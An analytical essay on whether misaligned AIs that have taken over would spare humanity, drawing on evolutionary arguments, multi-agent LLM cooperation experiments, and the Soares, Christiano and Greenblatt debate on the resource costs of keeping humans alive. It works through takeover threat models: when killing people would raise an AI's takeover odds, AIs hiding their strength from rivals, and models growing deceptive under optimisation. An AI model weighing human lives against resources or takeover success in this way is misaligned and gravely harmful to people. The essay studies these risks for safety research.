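Humans evolved under harsh competition, yet many of them care about strangers, and even about animals that can do nothing for them. This is hard to explain if concern for others mainly slows an agent down and competition removes every value that doesn't help its holder grow. The AI researcher Beren Millidge raised this objection in a talk in San Diego in December 2025, and published the transcript the following month. He was responding to Alexander's essay on Moloch, and he had in mind a world of perhaps trillions of AIs, none of which controls the rest.

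### Why one type doesn't always win

Millidge begins with the huge variety of plankton in the ocean. This variety is surprising because plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in water that is much the same everywhere, so a single superior species might be expected to replace all the others. One reason many species coexist is that an organism that spends energy on one ability has less for the rest, so species specialise. The presence of one species also creates openings for others.

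Another reason is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. As one type spreads, its rivals gain more from specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks.

Suppose some AIs live by mining and others by trading. Miners grow by 12% a year when they are very rare, but they lose one percentage point of growth for every tenth of the population they make up, because other AIs get better at exploiting them. Traders always grow by 6%. Miners' share of the population rises when they are 10% of it, because they grow by 11%, and falls when they are 90%, because they grow by only 3%. The population settles at 60% miners and 40% traders, where both grow by 6%.

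Suppose all the traders spare humans, and this lowers their growth to 5.9%. The population still settles at 61% miners and 39% traders, so the traders last indefinitely. In the earlier arithmetic, a lasting growth disadvantage like this would shrink their share toward zero.

However, this protects humans only while every trader cares about them. If a few traders stop caring and return to 6% growth, they will slowly replace the caring ones, because both make their living in the same way and being rare gives the caring ones no advantage. Frequency-dependent selection can preserve many ways of making a living while indifferent AIs take over each one. The plankton are therefore good evidence that harsh competition allows variety, but weak evidence about values, which Millidge agrees plankton presumably lack.

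### Cooperation as a way to win

Millidge mainly argues that competition creates cooperation, because a group that works together can defeat individuals who fight each other. Such a group has to deal with *defectors*, members who take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. He thinks many human values developed to help groups cooperate and deal with defectors. Friendship leads people to help each other, anger leads them to punish people who break agreements, and envy discourages anyone from becoming too powerful for the others to restrain. Societies then turned these drives into teachable principles, such as justice and honour.

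Millidge thinks AIs might develop something like these drives, since other animals have similar ones. He also disagrees with Alexander that spare resources protect human values. He thinks that without competition values drift, usually towards something strange that nobody wants.

AIs might cooperate much better than people do. They could exchange internal states directly, remember each other's conduct for longer, and inspect each other for signs of deception. They might even merge into what Millidge calls super-minds, as single cells once joined to form animals. A super-mind that wanted others to join would have to offer values they could accept, so it probably could not care only about paperclips. But those others would mostly be AIs, which might not ask for anything on behalf of humans.

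### Six conditions for cooperative values

Millidge thinks cooperative values arise only in some settings. He lists six conditions for them and discusses whether AIs would meet each one. The last column of the table applies the same conditions to humans after an AI takeover.

| Condition | Among AIs | Between AIs and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Plausible if no AI could defeat all the others together | Fails, because humans would add almost nothing to a coalition |
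| Gains from trade | Likely if AIs want many things, less so if one wants only paperclips and another only staplers | Small once machines do nearly all work better |
| Policing of defection | Perhaps easier than among people, if AIs can read each other's code | Humans would need other AIs to do it for them |
| Memory and reputation | Strong, because AIs can last a long time and forget little | Useful only if AIs care how other AIs treat humans |
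| Communication | Very fast | Slow, because humans rely on language |
| Limited computing power | Uncertain | An AI could easily work out that it can break a promise to humans safely |

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why equal power matters. In the usual version, each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. If one defection ends all cooperation, the defector gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 in every later round, so defecting doesn't pay as long as the chance of each further round is at least one half. But if humans could retaliate so weakly that an AI still got 4 points per round after defecting, the AI would gain by defecting however long the relationship was going to last.

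Humans and AIs could both gain from trade even if AIs were better at everything, but the humans' share of the gain would not necessarily pay for the land and energy they need to live.

The condition about computing power concerns whether AIs would have values at all. In Millidge's account, rules such as "do not steal" save people from working out each time whether they would get away with a theft. An AI that could calculate this reliably might cooperate almost all the time without holding any such rule.

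Several readers of the published talk replied that cooperation of this kind need not amount to human values. Someone who cooperates only because it benefits them will betray an ally when it no longer does, so their cooperation isn't friendship. Corporations also have reputations and keep agreements, but a world of only corporations would have nobody in it to benefit. One reader pointed to how humans have treated other species. Millidge agreed in the discussion that cooperation among AIs doesn't have to include humans.

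He tentatively suggests making as many AIs as possible share human values, so that they can band together against the few that don't, and connecting human brains to computers so that people can take part in the AIs' society. Both would have to happen before misaligned AIs took control.

### Why reciprocity and kinship would leave humans out

Hendrycks, who expects selection to favour selfish AIs, had already reviewed the ways cooperation evolves in nature. He concluded that most of them could lead AIs to cooperate with each other, but not with humans.

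With *direct reciprocity*, one individual helps another because it expects help in return. With *indirect reciprocity*, it helps in order to gain a good reputation. Hendrycks thinks both would lead AIs to help humans only while humans had something to offer, much as people often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens.

In *kin selection*, a gene for helping relatives spreads because the relatives probably carry it too. The usual condition is that relatedness times the recipient's gain must exceed the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the sibling must gain more than twice what the helper loses. Exact copies of an AI would have a relatedness of 1, so kin selection would favour helping a copy whenever it gained more than the helper lost. The relatedness between an AI and a human is about zero, so no benefit to the human would be large enough.

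*Group selection* favours groups whose members help each other. For it to favour kindness to humans, a mixed group of AIs and humans would have to outcompete a group of AIs alone, which Hendrycks thinks is unlikely unless the humans contribute something. Competition between groups can also make their members vicious to outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees.

Smarter AIs might instead reason their way to morality. Hendrycks objects that this would protect humans only under three conditions: moral truths exist and reason can discover them, those truths are good for humans, and AIs choose to act on them. The second might not hold, since a utilitarian AI could conclude that replacing humans with happier machines would produce more pleasure. Even if each condition had an independent 70% chance of holding, all three would hold only about a third of the time.

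Hendrycks is more hopeful about well-designed incentives, artificial consciences, and institutions in which cooperators unite against exploiters. Humans would have to set up most of these while they still can.

His review explains why AIs might gain nothing by helping humans, but that doesn't mean they would gain something by harming them. People and ravens rarely help each other, but there are still plenty of ravens. Indifference would be much more dangerous to humans if AIs were converting the whole planet to industrial use.

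### Experiments with populations of language models

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early test of some of these ideas on language models. Twelve agents running on the same model played a donor game, each starting with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, one member of every pair could give units to the other, who received twice the amount given. No two agents met more than once, so an agent could gain from giving only through its reputation. After each game the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations.

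Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous in three of five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its resources in those runs, but 44% and 47% in the other two, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome. GPT-4o agents became less cooperative in all five runs. Allowing donors to spend resources to punish others helped Claude agents but hurt Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which punished too often. The experiment had no comparison group without selection, so part of the change may reflect how each model tends to rewrite strategies.

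*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced a different design, in which models write whole strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma after being told to take an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied this design to four newer models with three styles of prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar ran each set-up 500 times, using populations of 12 in which more successful attitudes spread until only one remained.

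When the three attitudes started out equally common, the aggressive one would have won a third of the time by chance. Averaged over all the models and prompts, it won 13% of the time, so selection clearly worked against it. But when each move had a 10% chance of being the opposite of what the player intended, aggression won 29% of the time. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggression would have won 67% of the time by chance. It won 42% of the time without errors and about 65% with them. Errors therefore removed most of cooperation's advantage but didn't give aggression much of one.

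Results also vary between companies' models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the most aggressive outcomes and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative. Zúñiga Bolívar notes a similar pattern in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers seven tournaments and almost 32,000 decisions.

Cooperation did much worse in large anonymous groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users over 2,000 generations. Some users told their agents to be selfish and others told them to serve the group, and users tended to copy the AI model and instructions of higher-scoring users. In groups of 64, only 9% to 19% of users were still telling their agents to serve the group at the end, depending on the game. In groups of four, the figure was 40% in one game, 56% in another, but only 18% in a third.

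Willis and colleagues think group selection explains the difference. If half the population is cooperative, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only cooperators, and such a group can do very well. For a group of 64, the chance is less than one in 10 billion billion. AIs that dealt with each other mostly in small, stable groups might therefore keep cooperative habits that a huge anonymous market would eliminate.

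A game's rules can matter even more than its size. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games that tempt players to defect. They added mechanisms that could make cooperation worthwhile. To simulate selection, they let each model's share of the population grow when the model earned more than average and shrink when it earned less. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everybody defects and 100% the payoff when everybody cooperates.

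| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with new partners every round | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator who can act for the players | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

This is good evidence for Millidge's claim that competition can strengthen cooperation. It also supports the reply to him, because the models mostly justified their choices by self-interest. Repeated play, mediators and contracts all work because each player can affect what the others get, which humans could hardly do after a takeover. Reputation could in principle protect them, since it lets third parties respond to how an AI treats someone weaker, but it was the least effective of the mechanisms.

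Reading each other's code may not be enough to secure cooperation either. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents submit programs that could read their opponents' programs before acting. Some agents maximised their payoff, some did so while avoiding deception and exploitation, and others used deception where it helped. In a prisoner's dilemma, selection could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive agents. In a coin-collecting game, it left only the plain payoff maximisers. In a separate test, the best model was 88% accurate at predicting whether a program would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner. An AI's neural network would probably be much harder to read than these short programs.

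Competition for human approval doesn't make AIs honest with humans, even when humans hand out the rewards. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, although the models had instructions to stay truthful.

### Kindness as a by-product

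None of these experiments includes players who, like humans after a takeover, can neither reward nor punish anyone. Competition would preserve kindness towards humans only if that kindness came with something that AIs reward in each other.

Reputation might provide such a link. In a standard model that Vallinder and Hughes describe, helping only those with a good record is stable against free riders if q × b > c, where q is the chance of knowing the recipient's record, b is the benefit to the recipient, and c is the cost of helping. If the benefit is twice the cost, players must know each other's records more than half the time.

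To protect humans, AIs would also have to count how an AI treats humans as part of its record, and refuse to help AIs that harmed humans even when working with them was profitable. An AI that ignored this rule would do better than one that followed it, unless other AIs punished it too.

AIs might have a selfish reason to adopt a rule of this kind, since any of them could one day be weaker than newer AIs and would then benefit from a norm against the strong destroying the weak. But such a norm could protect outdated AIs without protecting humans. Humans often apply moral rules broadly because exceptions are hard to judge, whereas AIs could very easily define and check an exception that excludes biological humans. And if AIs could inspect each other's code, they wouldn't need to judge a partner's trustworthiness by how it treats humans, just as the lenders in Bostrom's example prefer bank statements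 to expensive watches.

Kindness could also survive because it shares a cause with some other trait that selection favours. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this kind of link with 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for pay. The agents ran on the same model with different instructions. Agents with altered copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. When the market charged agents for every piece of text they wrote but didn't penalise mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% in 25 rounds, while it didn't fall in a comparison group without selection. Selection favoured short answers, and the model makes more mistakes when it doesn't write out its working.

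A link between traits could also benefit humans. Pilgrim and colleagues cite research in which training models to write insecure code made them misbehave much more broadly, which suggests that different kinds of good conduct are connected in current models. If models learn both honesty towards other AIs and concern for humans from human writing, selection for honest partners might preserve some concern for humans too.

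This seems the most plausible way for kindness to the powerless to survive as a by-product, at least while AIs still resemble the ones that humans trained. It could fail if an AI that designs its own successors found out how to keep the honesty without the concern. But sparing humans takes so few resources that the AI would gain very little by removing the concern, and might never have a reason to try.

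## What it would cost an AI to keep humans alive

A single AI that already controls everything has no rival to fall behind, so what it would give up to keep humans alive is the simplest to estimate. *But why would the AI kill us?*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why such an AI would kill people if it were completely indifferent to them. The AI could burn plants and animals for energy. The Sun has far more energy, but the AI could take both, and it would leave the biosphere alone only if harvesting it used more energy than it yielded. If the AI built a *Dyson sphere*, a shell of collectors around the Sun, Earth would freeze.

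Soares also pointed out that people who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thought killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt. Humans still keep some horses because they like them, and an AI that liked humans might keep some humans too. But Soares thought that making an AI care even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

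He did not estimate how much the AI would gain. He wrote from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. Even if that were true of the whole planet, a finished Dyson sphere would collect the same energy in less than half a millisecond. The biosphere is therefore useful mainly at the start, when the AI has little else. Yudkowsky gives this reason in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, saying that burning everything on Earth's surface would let an AI start colonising the universe slightly earlier.

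### Christiano's reply

Christiano objected in the comments that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Most of that gain would come from saving time. An AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and Christiano thought the by-products of industry would do this long before the AI built a Dyson sphere. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

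He added that MIRI's views, which he found implausible, would suggest hours or days. So the faster someone expects an AI's industry to grow, the less they should expect the AI to lose by sparing people.

When so little is at stake, a very weak preference can determine what happens. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano noted that people would spend much more than that on many goals, including treating fictional characters well. An AI with an equally weak preference about humans would act on it, whether that meant keeping them alive or killing them. He estimated the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover at about 50%. He thought these deaths were more likely to come from conflict between AIs, the takeover itself, or unusual preferences (such as wanting to turn Earth in particular into a data centre) than from indifference alone.

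Soares replied that his post was only about AIs that don't care at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of them, which he would still count as killing everyone. Shulman agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment. He argued that most people care more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies, so writers shouldn't predict near-certain death without good reason.

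### Earth's share of the sunlight

One cost is easy to work out. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, was answering people who think AIs will ignore Earth because the solar system has so much else in it. Earth catches a disc of sunlight with an area of πR², where R is its radius. By the time sunlight has travelled Earth's distance from the Sun, d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth's share is therefore

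πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

Earth has a radius of about 6,400 km and orbits 150 million km from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, a little under half a billionth. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to spare that sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but his wealth gives him no reason to spend $77 on something he doesn't want. Trading with the AI wouldn't solve the problem either, since humans would have to make better use of the sunlight, by the AI's standards, than the AI could.

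Readers disputed the example. One pointed out that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so a prediction that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another said that giving everyone $77 would use up a very large part of Arnault's fortune, whereas an AI would have only one Earth to spare. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this, noting that Arnault would run out of money after a little over two billion gifts of $77 and could spend $77 in far more ways than that. So the disagreement is about whether humans are just one of countless things an AI could use its resources for, or have some special claim because they already exist.

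The essay leaves that open. It argues only, and correctly, that the size of the solar system can't save humans unless the AI cares about them.

If an AI had only the Sun's energy for its first hundred years and left Earth its sunlight throughout, it would give up half a billionth of its energy, which would set it back by about 1.4 seconds. It could also keep people alive on much less than all of Earth's sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food wastes most of the light that falls on the crops, but even if feeding everyone took a thousand times as much energy, that would be under half a percent of Earth's sunlight.

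### What a delay costs

An AI loses something by delaying, even without rivals, because space is expanding and a spacecraft that leaves later can reach fewer galaxies. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) estimates the loss at about one part in five billion of humanity's potential each year.

The figure follows from numbers in a later paper, *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021). Light that leaves Earth now can eventually reach places that are currently up to 16.5 billion light-years away. For light that leaves a year later, that limit is one light-year shorter. The radius of the reachable region therefore shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion a year, and its volume by about three times that fraction, or one part in 5.5 billion. This assumes that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. If it didn't, a delay would put even less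 out of reach.

At Ord's rate, a month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion. This is within Christiano's range, which runs from a trillionth (a delay of about two days) to a billionth (five years).

These figures also assume that the AI is patient. An AI that valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.08% of what it cared about by waiting a month. That is about 50 million times a patient AI's loss, and a very weak concern for humans would no longer outweigh it.

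### Shelters or a living planet

The most detailed recent estimates come from Ryan Greenblatt. In his Redwood Research notes, cited earlier, and the discussion below them, he separates three things an AI might preserve.

Keeping Earth habitable would take more of the AI's resources than the other ways of keeping humans alive, because the AI would have to do more of its early building elsewhere in the solar system. Greenblatt thinks this would delay it by less than three years, and probably by less than one. Even a three-year delay would reduce the resources it could eventually obtain by about one part in 1.7 billion.

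Keeping people alive in shelters while industry ruined the planet around them would delay the AI less. The AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters, pause if necessary while it moved people in, and then carry on. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Moving eight billion people in a month means moving about 3,000 every second, so he must be assuming a great deal of industry.

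Scanning people's brains and keeping them as software would take the fewest resources, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI has. Greenblatt counts this as death if the people wouldn't accept it even on reflection. But scanning would save the AI little, because it would still have to round people up before they died.

A commenter thought that even a short delay would be a large loss, because it would put a great many galaxies out of reach. Greenblatt agreed that the absolute loss was large but said he was talking about the fraction lost. They never fully resolved which measure to use, and the choice greatly affects what it means for an AI to care slightly about humans.

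### Which cost is largest

Sparing humans can reduce the resources available to an AI by using some of them continuously, causing a one-off delay, or increasing the AI's risk of losing control. The table compares these losses as fractions of everything the AI could ever reach, using Ord's rate for delays and Sandberg's count of about 10²² reachable stars.

| What the AI gives up | Kind of cost | Fraction of everything reachable |
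|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, permanently | Standing cost | 5 in 10³² |
| The whole Sun, permanently | Standing cost | 1 in 10²² |
| One month | One-off delay | 1 in 60 billion |
| One year | One-off delay | 1 in 5 billion |
| A 0.1% higher chance of failing to take over | Risk | 1 in 1,000 |

Once the AI is secure, the delay is by far its largest loss from sparing humans. Greenblatt says giving humans a whole star would be negligible by comparison. This considerably weakens the selection argument, because selection compounds ongoing losses, and almost none of the loss from sparing humans is ongoing.

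Before the AI is secure, risk matters much more to it than delay. If killing people raised its chance of taking over by a tenth of a percentage point, an AI that wanted as many resources as possible would gain as much from killing them as from avoiding a delay of about five million years. Very slight concern for humans wouldn't stop it. Greenblatt accepts this, and thinks only a strong wish to keep people alive would greatly reduce deaths during a takeover.

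Killing people might also make a takeover harder. Greenblatt points out that coups often succeed with little bloodshed, that an AI may need human allies for a while, and that mass killing could provoke a stronger response before the AI is ready. A commenter replied that people who seize a country usually want someone to rule, whereas an AI might not need anyone. The balance probably depends on how much stronger the AI is, since an AI only slightly stronger than humanity has the most to fear from leaving people alive.

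Some risk would remain after the takeover, which was Soares's worry about a second superintelligence. A one-in-a-billion chance that humans would eventually ruin everything would be as bad for the AI as a five-year delay, so it would have to make the danger extremely small. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could do this with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Shulman suggested assigning each person several superintelligent guards, which he said would use little energy compared with the person's own body. If the AI can already run its own society securely, it should be able to guard one small habitat. So Soares's argument is strong when an AI has only just won but becomes weak once it has been in control for years.

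### Greenblatt's odds

In his notes, Greenblatt uses these costs to estimate rough probabilities, all of which assume that misaligned AIs have taken over. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Together these give about a 70% chance that such a motive exists and is enough to protect people from industrial expansion.

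He estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity and a 15% chance that it kills everyone, after some adjustments, mainly for the possibility of stronger motives. His overall estimate also includes deaths during the takeover and the risk from AIs that actively want to kill or alter people. In total, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%.

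His estimates have moved in both directions. In an earlier comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people and a two-thirds chance that they would then kill everyone, or about a one-third chance of extinction overall. He later lowered the first figure to perhaps 20%. After publishing the 2025 notes, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people, or does something equally bad to them, from 25% to perhaps 35%.

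Less than half of his optimism comes from the idea that AIs would care about humans. He sees only a 35% chance that they would care enough, for their own reasons, to give up a ten-billionth of their resources, or about half a year. He relies more on the possibility that distant or alien civilisations would reward an AI for sparing people. Someone who doubts that should expect considerably more deaths than he does.

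John Clark Levin (2026) thinks a takeover would probably kill about 89% of people on average, because outcomes between widespread survival and extinction are unlikely. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die as a side effect while others survived, the AI would have to care enough to disarm people without killing them, but too little to avoid killing billions of them afterwards. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would consider how many galaxies it would lose by sparing humans, because current models that defy humans often seem to behave irrationally.

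His first point seems less convincing if the AI could disarm everyone before its industry became dangerous. His point about irrationality is harder to answer, because even if keeping people alive would take few resources, that protects them only from an AI that takes this into account.

### What "caring slightly" means

Greenblatt's estimates also depend on how an AI's concern for humans would scale with its wealth. A commenter on his notes argued that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of your resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI might like having humans around and still prefer an extra galaxy.

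By the figures above, an AI that could reach 10²² stars would lose about 170 billion of them by waiting a month, more than the commenter's figure of 100 billion for our whole galaxy. Suppose the AI values every star equally and would give up a million stars to save humanity. That is a lot of concern by human standards, but the AI would not wait a month, because it decides by the number of stars lost, even when they are a tiny fraction of the total.

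The AI might value each doubling of its resources equally, however much it already has. In that case, it would wait the month if it valued saving humanity as much as increasing its resources by a billionth, because the delay would reduce them by only a sixtieth of that amount. It would make the same choice whether it could reach one galaxy or billions.

Greenblatt replied that he meant the second kind of concern, in which an AI is willing to use about a billionth of its resources even after learning that it is extremely rich. He agreed that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would probably not keep humans alive. But he pointed out that people often don't think that way. Even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, or wipe out an alien species to take its planet.

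The commenter accepted that people often behave like this, but thought it a poor description of AIs trained by reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky gives a related reason for doubt. Training might leave an AI with a hundred drives, and probably at least one of them could always be satisfied a little better with more energy. If the AI adds its drives together, that drive will dominate once the resources are large enough. If the drives instead bargain, as factions in a parliament do, a weak one might keep a small share of the resources.

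A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would have no wish to create humans, but it would leave existing ones alone without weighing their lives against the resources it could gain, much as a person might never consider robbing a neighbour. This seems closer to how people treat each other than that kind of calculation, though nobody knows whether an AI would keep respecting boundaries as it tried to make its own values more consistent.

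Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that even a guaranteed share would help. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI's other preferences would distort a small preference for humans. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might edit them too. It might also grant people's wishes without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. Yudkowsky says in the Bankless interview that a tiny amount of caring would be enough to save humanity, but that getting an AI to care even that much is basically the same problem as getting it to care completely.

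Christiano answers that when people try to help other creatures and find that the creatures hate the help, they usually try something else. He thinks an AI could have the same ordinary kindness without a perfect theory of what humans want. Many of the failures that Soares and Yudkowsky describe also require an AI that is trying to improve people's lives or grant their wishes. An AI that only had to leave people alive in tolerable conditions would need to get much less right, although it would still have to want to leave them as they are.

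## How rivalry between AIs changes that cost

Christiano guessed that sparing humans would delay an AI by about a month. If an AI without rivals waited that long, it would lose only about one part in 60 billion of what it could otherwise reach. But a rival could take whatever the AI failed to claim during that month. This is why Christiano, in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He added that an AI at war might also take people's resources because it needed those resources to win.

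Soares replied that he didn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it is for a single AI to gain an advantage decisive enough to end the fight quickly. If Soares is right, small handicaps have little time to add up, and the winner soon has no rivals and can wait a month without falling behind. But people would have to survive the fight first, and a delay of a few days may matter most when the fight is short and close.

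### A month's delay against an equal rival

How much a delay matters follows from a short calculation, which is this reference's own. Suppose two AIs are the same size and each doubles its resources every D months. One of them stops growing for d months to make sure people survive, and then continues at its old rate. After t months, its rival has doubled t/D times and it has doubled (t − d)/D times. Its size relative to its rival is therefore

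2^((t − d)/D) / 2^(t/D) = 2^(−d/D)

The time t cancels out, so while both AIs keep doubling, the one that waited stays at the same fraction of its rival's size. The table gives this fraction for several delays.

| Doubling time | Two-day delay | One-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.996 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| One month | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Two weeks | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.00000001 |

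If two AIs' resources double every year and one AI waits a month, it ends up with 48.6% of their combined resources instead of 50%. It loses 2.9% of what it would otherwise have had, which is more than a billion times the fraction it would lose without a rival. (Dividing a month by 10 billion years of expansion gives a loss without a rival of about one part in 100 billion, which makes the contrast slightly larger.) If resources double every two weeks, the AI that waits ends up with only 18% of the total.

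Suppose an AI would give up a billionth of its resources to save humanity. Without a rival, it could wait about five years. Against an equal rival, it would wait only about a tenth of a second if both doubled their resources every year. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that AIs would care enough to use over a thousandth of their resources to keep people alive. But against an equal rival, giving up a thousandth would allow a delay of only about a day.

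All of the extra loss comes from waiting alone. If both AIs wait a month, neither loses any of its share to the other, and each again loses only about one part in 60 billion.

### How fast an AI economy might double

According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), countries' output has recently been doubling roughly every 30 years. At that rate, a month's delay would leave an AI 0.2% smaller than its rival. An economy run by AIs and robots would probably grow much faster. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses standard data on US industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Forethought thinks it plausible that physical infrastructure could eventually double in a few weeks. The one-year estimate has better support, so the first row of the table is probably the best guide to the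 early years after a takeover.

Faster growth would probably also shorten the delay, because an industry that doubles every two weeks can build shelters quickly. If building the shelters always took half the doubling time, the AI would end up at 71% of its rival's size no matter how fast they grew. The smallest numbers in the table are therefore unlikely.

Some parts of the job might not speed up, though. Moving eight billion people into shelters in two days means moving about 46,000 every second without injuring them. Keeping Earth habitable could be even harder to speed up, because the planet can shed only so much waste heat without becoming too hot for people. An AI that wanted to protect the climate would have to limit its industry on Earth no matter how good its technology was.

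Growth might also accelerate as an economy gets bigger. Forethought models this possibility for countries with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's initial output and k determines how strongly its size speeds up its growth. Output would become infinite at a certain date, so the equation can only be right for a while. Suppose two AIs grow this way, one a month behind the other. A year before the leader reaches that date, the second AI is 92% of the leader's size. A month before, it is half the leader's size, and a week before, it is 19%. Under this kind of growth, a one-off delay leaves the second AI further behind in relative terms as time goes on.

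Forethought doubts this result mainly because countries that are behind can copy technology that the leader had to discover. Trade also weakens the result, because countries that trade with each other grow partly as a single economy. In the model, one country can outgrow all the others combined only if it starts with more than half of world output. AIs would probably copy and trade too. An AI that spent a month protecting people could use its rival's newest designs afterwards, but it would still have fewer factories and less territory.

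### When growth slows

An AI that waited a month always has the resources its rival had a month earlier, so the gap between them is the rival's growth over the past month. If growth slows until doubling takes a century, the gap shrinks to 0.06%. If the AIs later spread through space in all directions at a steady speed, their resources grow roughly with the cube of time. After a thousand years, the AI that waited would have 0.025% less than its rival, and after 10 billion years, one part in 40 billion less. That is close to what it would have lost with no rival.

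But it can catch up like this only if it has its own territory to grow into. If both AIs are using up the same solar system, they stop growing at the same time, and the gap at that moment remains. With yearly doubling, one AI would keep 51.4% of the solar system and the other 48.6%. Humans are therefore in the most danger while rivals are growing fast and claiming resources that neither can replace, which is also when industry would threaten Earth.

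A microbial strain growing on a limited food supply can similarly lose ground because it takes longer to start growing (a longer *lag*) or because it takes longer to double. *Growth tradeoffs produce complex microbial communities on a single limiting resource* models the two effects separately. A difference in lag has the same effect on selection however much the population grows afterwards. The effect of a difference in doubling time is proportional to the logarithm of total growth, so it is twice as large when the population grows a millionfold as when it grows a thousandfold. For an AI, a one-off delay to save humans is like a longer lag, and continuing to use resources on them is like slower doubling.

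A lag can still add up if it recurs. Gjuvsland, Zörgö and colleagues (2016), in *Disentangling genetic and epigenetic determinants of ultrafast adaptation*, grew yeast for 250 generations in repeated batches, each of which began with a new lag. At about five generations per batch, that makes around 50 lags. If one strain's lag were longer by a tenth of a doubling time, it would be about 7% smaller than its rival after one batch and a thirty-second of its rival's size after 50. An AI would fall behind in this way if it repeatedly had to stop growing to protect people, but not if it only had to move them to safety once.

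### When a small lead wins everything

So far we have assumed that each AI keeps a share of resources in proportion to its size, but the contest might be more unequal. In Sandberg's model of a race for the stars, the group with more resources takes every target if each side can see what the other is doing. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system's resources.

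If a small lead wins everything, the danger of waiting depends on how close the race is. An AI exactly level with its rival would lose everything by waiting a month, but two AIs would rarely be exactly level. Suppose the first AI ready to launch into space wins, and each is equally likely to be first. If the gap between their launch dates is random, with a typical size (standard deviation) of one year, waiting a month lowers an AI's chance of winning from 50% to about 47%. The chance falls only to 49.7% if the typical gap is ten years, but to 16% if it is a month.

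An AI that knew it was several years ahead could therefore spare humans without much risk. One that was several years behind would gain little from killing them, unless it could use their deaths against its rival. The worst case for humans is a close race, or one in which neither AI can tell how close it is. AIs preparing for a fight would have good reasons to hide their strength from each other, so they might treat a race as close even when it wasn't.

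Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. That would reduce the danger to humans from rivalry if it happened before anyone had to choose between speed and human lives, but increase it if several AIs were racing for the advantage.

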